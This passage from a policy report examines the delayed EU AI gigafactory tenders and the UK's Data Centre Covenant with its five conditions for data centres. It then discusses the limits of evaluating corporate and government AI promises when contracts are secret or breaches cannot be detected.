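By early December 2026 the EU had not yet chosen any gigafactories. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but in October the Commission, having received none, moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Having no bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders on large tenders tend to wait until the last days. The next delay is more informative, because it shows that some governments had still not committed their share of the funding 21 months after the Paris announcement. On 5 November the EU body in charge moved the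 deadline for the medium-sized projects again, to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments.

Companies were at least preparing to bid. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a consortium that includes Nokia and Nscale, the company behind the delayed Loughton project. The consortium had named sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia and was still looking for one in Sweden. Winners will have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so the public buyers probably won't pay for any computing time before 2028.

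The gigafactories are only one part of InvestAI. The EU has also put money into AI factories and research, but it is very hard to say how much it has spent. *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), a guest article by Open Future for the digital rights network EDRi, describes a "significant transparency gap" between the announcements and the flow of money. Open Future's *From frameworks to factories* (2026) records that the EU has announced a further €100 billion in a later package on technological sovereignty.

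On the last question, InvestAI mostly adds capacity. The Commission calls it a partnership for "trustworthy AI", and EUbusiness reports that models developed in the gigafactories will follow EU standards on safety and ethics. The AI Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever their makers train them, so the gigafactories add little on that point. The public share of computing time may matter more, because it could serve the aim of wider access that governments endorsed in New Delhi.

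### The UK's Data Centre Covenant

A government can also use capacity to obtain better conduct, by giving help only to companies that meet its conditions. Britain tried this on 28 October 2026 with HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which came out with the autumn budget. It has five tests for data centres:

- They pay a fair share of energy costs, so that households don't pick up the bill.
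- They invest in the local community, under a plan that the developer draws up with local people.
- They limit their use of energy and water and reuse waste heat where they can. New centres should have a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, which means that for every 100 megawatts their computers use, cooling and everything else may take at most 30 more.
- They create jobs and apprenticeships and favour British suppliers.
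- They strengthen national security, for instance by giving the health service reliable computing power.

The government only "encourages" most data centres to meet these tests, but "strategic" ones must meet them to qualify for extra help. *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists this help, which includes reserved grid connections and places in the queue that other projects have given up. The government says it will support faster delivery "in return for responsible development" (quoted in Woollacott, *Data Centre Covenant*, 2026).

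This is an explicit exchange, unlike anything between governments and investors in Paris. The design is promising because the government is offering something developers badly want. Nscale lost Microsoft as a customer at Loughton while waiting for grid power. A company in that position would probably agree to provide many apprenticeships in return for a connection before 2030.

Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centres there, called the covenant "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander 2026, *Completely lacking in teeth*). She is right about developers that don't need the government's help, since Clark and colleagues describe the covenant as voluntary and Bot Mutiny found no penalty for missing a test. But a developer that does need help could face years of delay if it lost its place in the grid queue, so her criticism goes too far in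 that case.

How enforceable the covenant is will depend on when officials check compliance. If they check before granting a grid connection, they can refuse it. Once a data centre is running and hospitals rely on it, they can hardly threaten to cut it off because the operator trained too few apprentices. The government could instead write the tests into a contract with financial penalties, or release grid capacity in stages as the developer meets each test.

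A developer could meet the environmental test for clean operation and be rewarded with permission to burn gas. Some of the most favoured sites may be allowed to generate their own power while they wait for the grid, and Clark and colleagues give gas turbines as an example. A government spokesperson told Alexander that exceptions to clean power would come "only in extremely limited circumstances".

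When the Treasury published the covenant, it had not yet defined "strategic" or set a minimum for local investment, so developers could not tell from the text whether they qualified or how much they would have to pay. The answers to the third and sixth questions are therefore poor for now, but the government can improve both without new promises from anyone.

The covenant also shows that the phrase "risk from AI" needs to be used carefully. All five tests concern the data centre or the country's control of computing power, not what a model can do, so a developer could pass them all while training a system that its own staff considered dangerous. The covenant does govern buildings, bills and water, but it should be listed separately from safety frameworks, and a minister who cited it as an AI safety measure would be using "safety" too loosely.

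### Where the questions fail

Outsiders can't answer several of these questions when a contract is secret. A lease between two private companies may have a generous exit clause that neither has disclosed, and a government can announce a "contract" that turns out to be unsigned, as Britain did with Nscale. An outsider should write "unknown" instead of guessing, and treat the promise as a stated ambition until there is better evidence. This will sometimes be unfair to a company that has a firm contract and good commercial reasons for keeping it private. The company can fix that without revealing the price by publishing the contract's date, the parties and the share of the sum it would owe if it cancelled.

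Some breaches can't be detected even when the promise is public and exact. A developer may promise to guard its model weights, but a thief who copies them may leave no trace. It may promise to test every model it uses internally, but outsiders may not know that a particular model exists. For such promises, whistleblower protection and inspectors with access to the company can provide the check that the fifth question shows is missing.

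A conditional promise may go untested for years. In Seoul, companies promised to withhold any model above a risk threshold, but they may never admit to having built one. Someone who records "no breach so far" is correct but has learned almost nothing about whether a company would keep the promise if doing so cost it a billion dollars.

The eighth question also has a limit, because old press releases can't show whether the company would have invested without the summit. Only the company knows that, and it has good reason to let the host take the credit.

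The last question is the most open to argument. The same chips can run a chatbot or a safety institute's tests, so computing capacity may reduce risk if the right people get to use it. Some people also believe that a country is safer if it trains its own advanced models, so they would count a data centre as a safety measure. The questions can't settle that disagreement, but to answer them, anyone who makes the claim has to name the risk and explain how the data centre reduces it.
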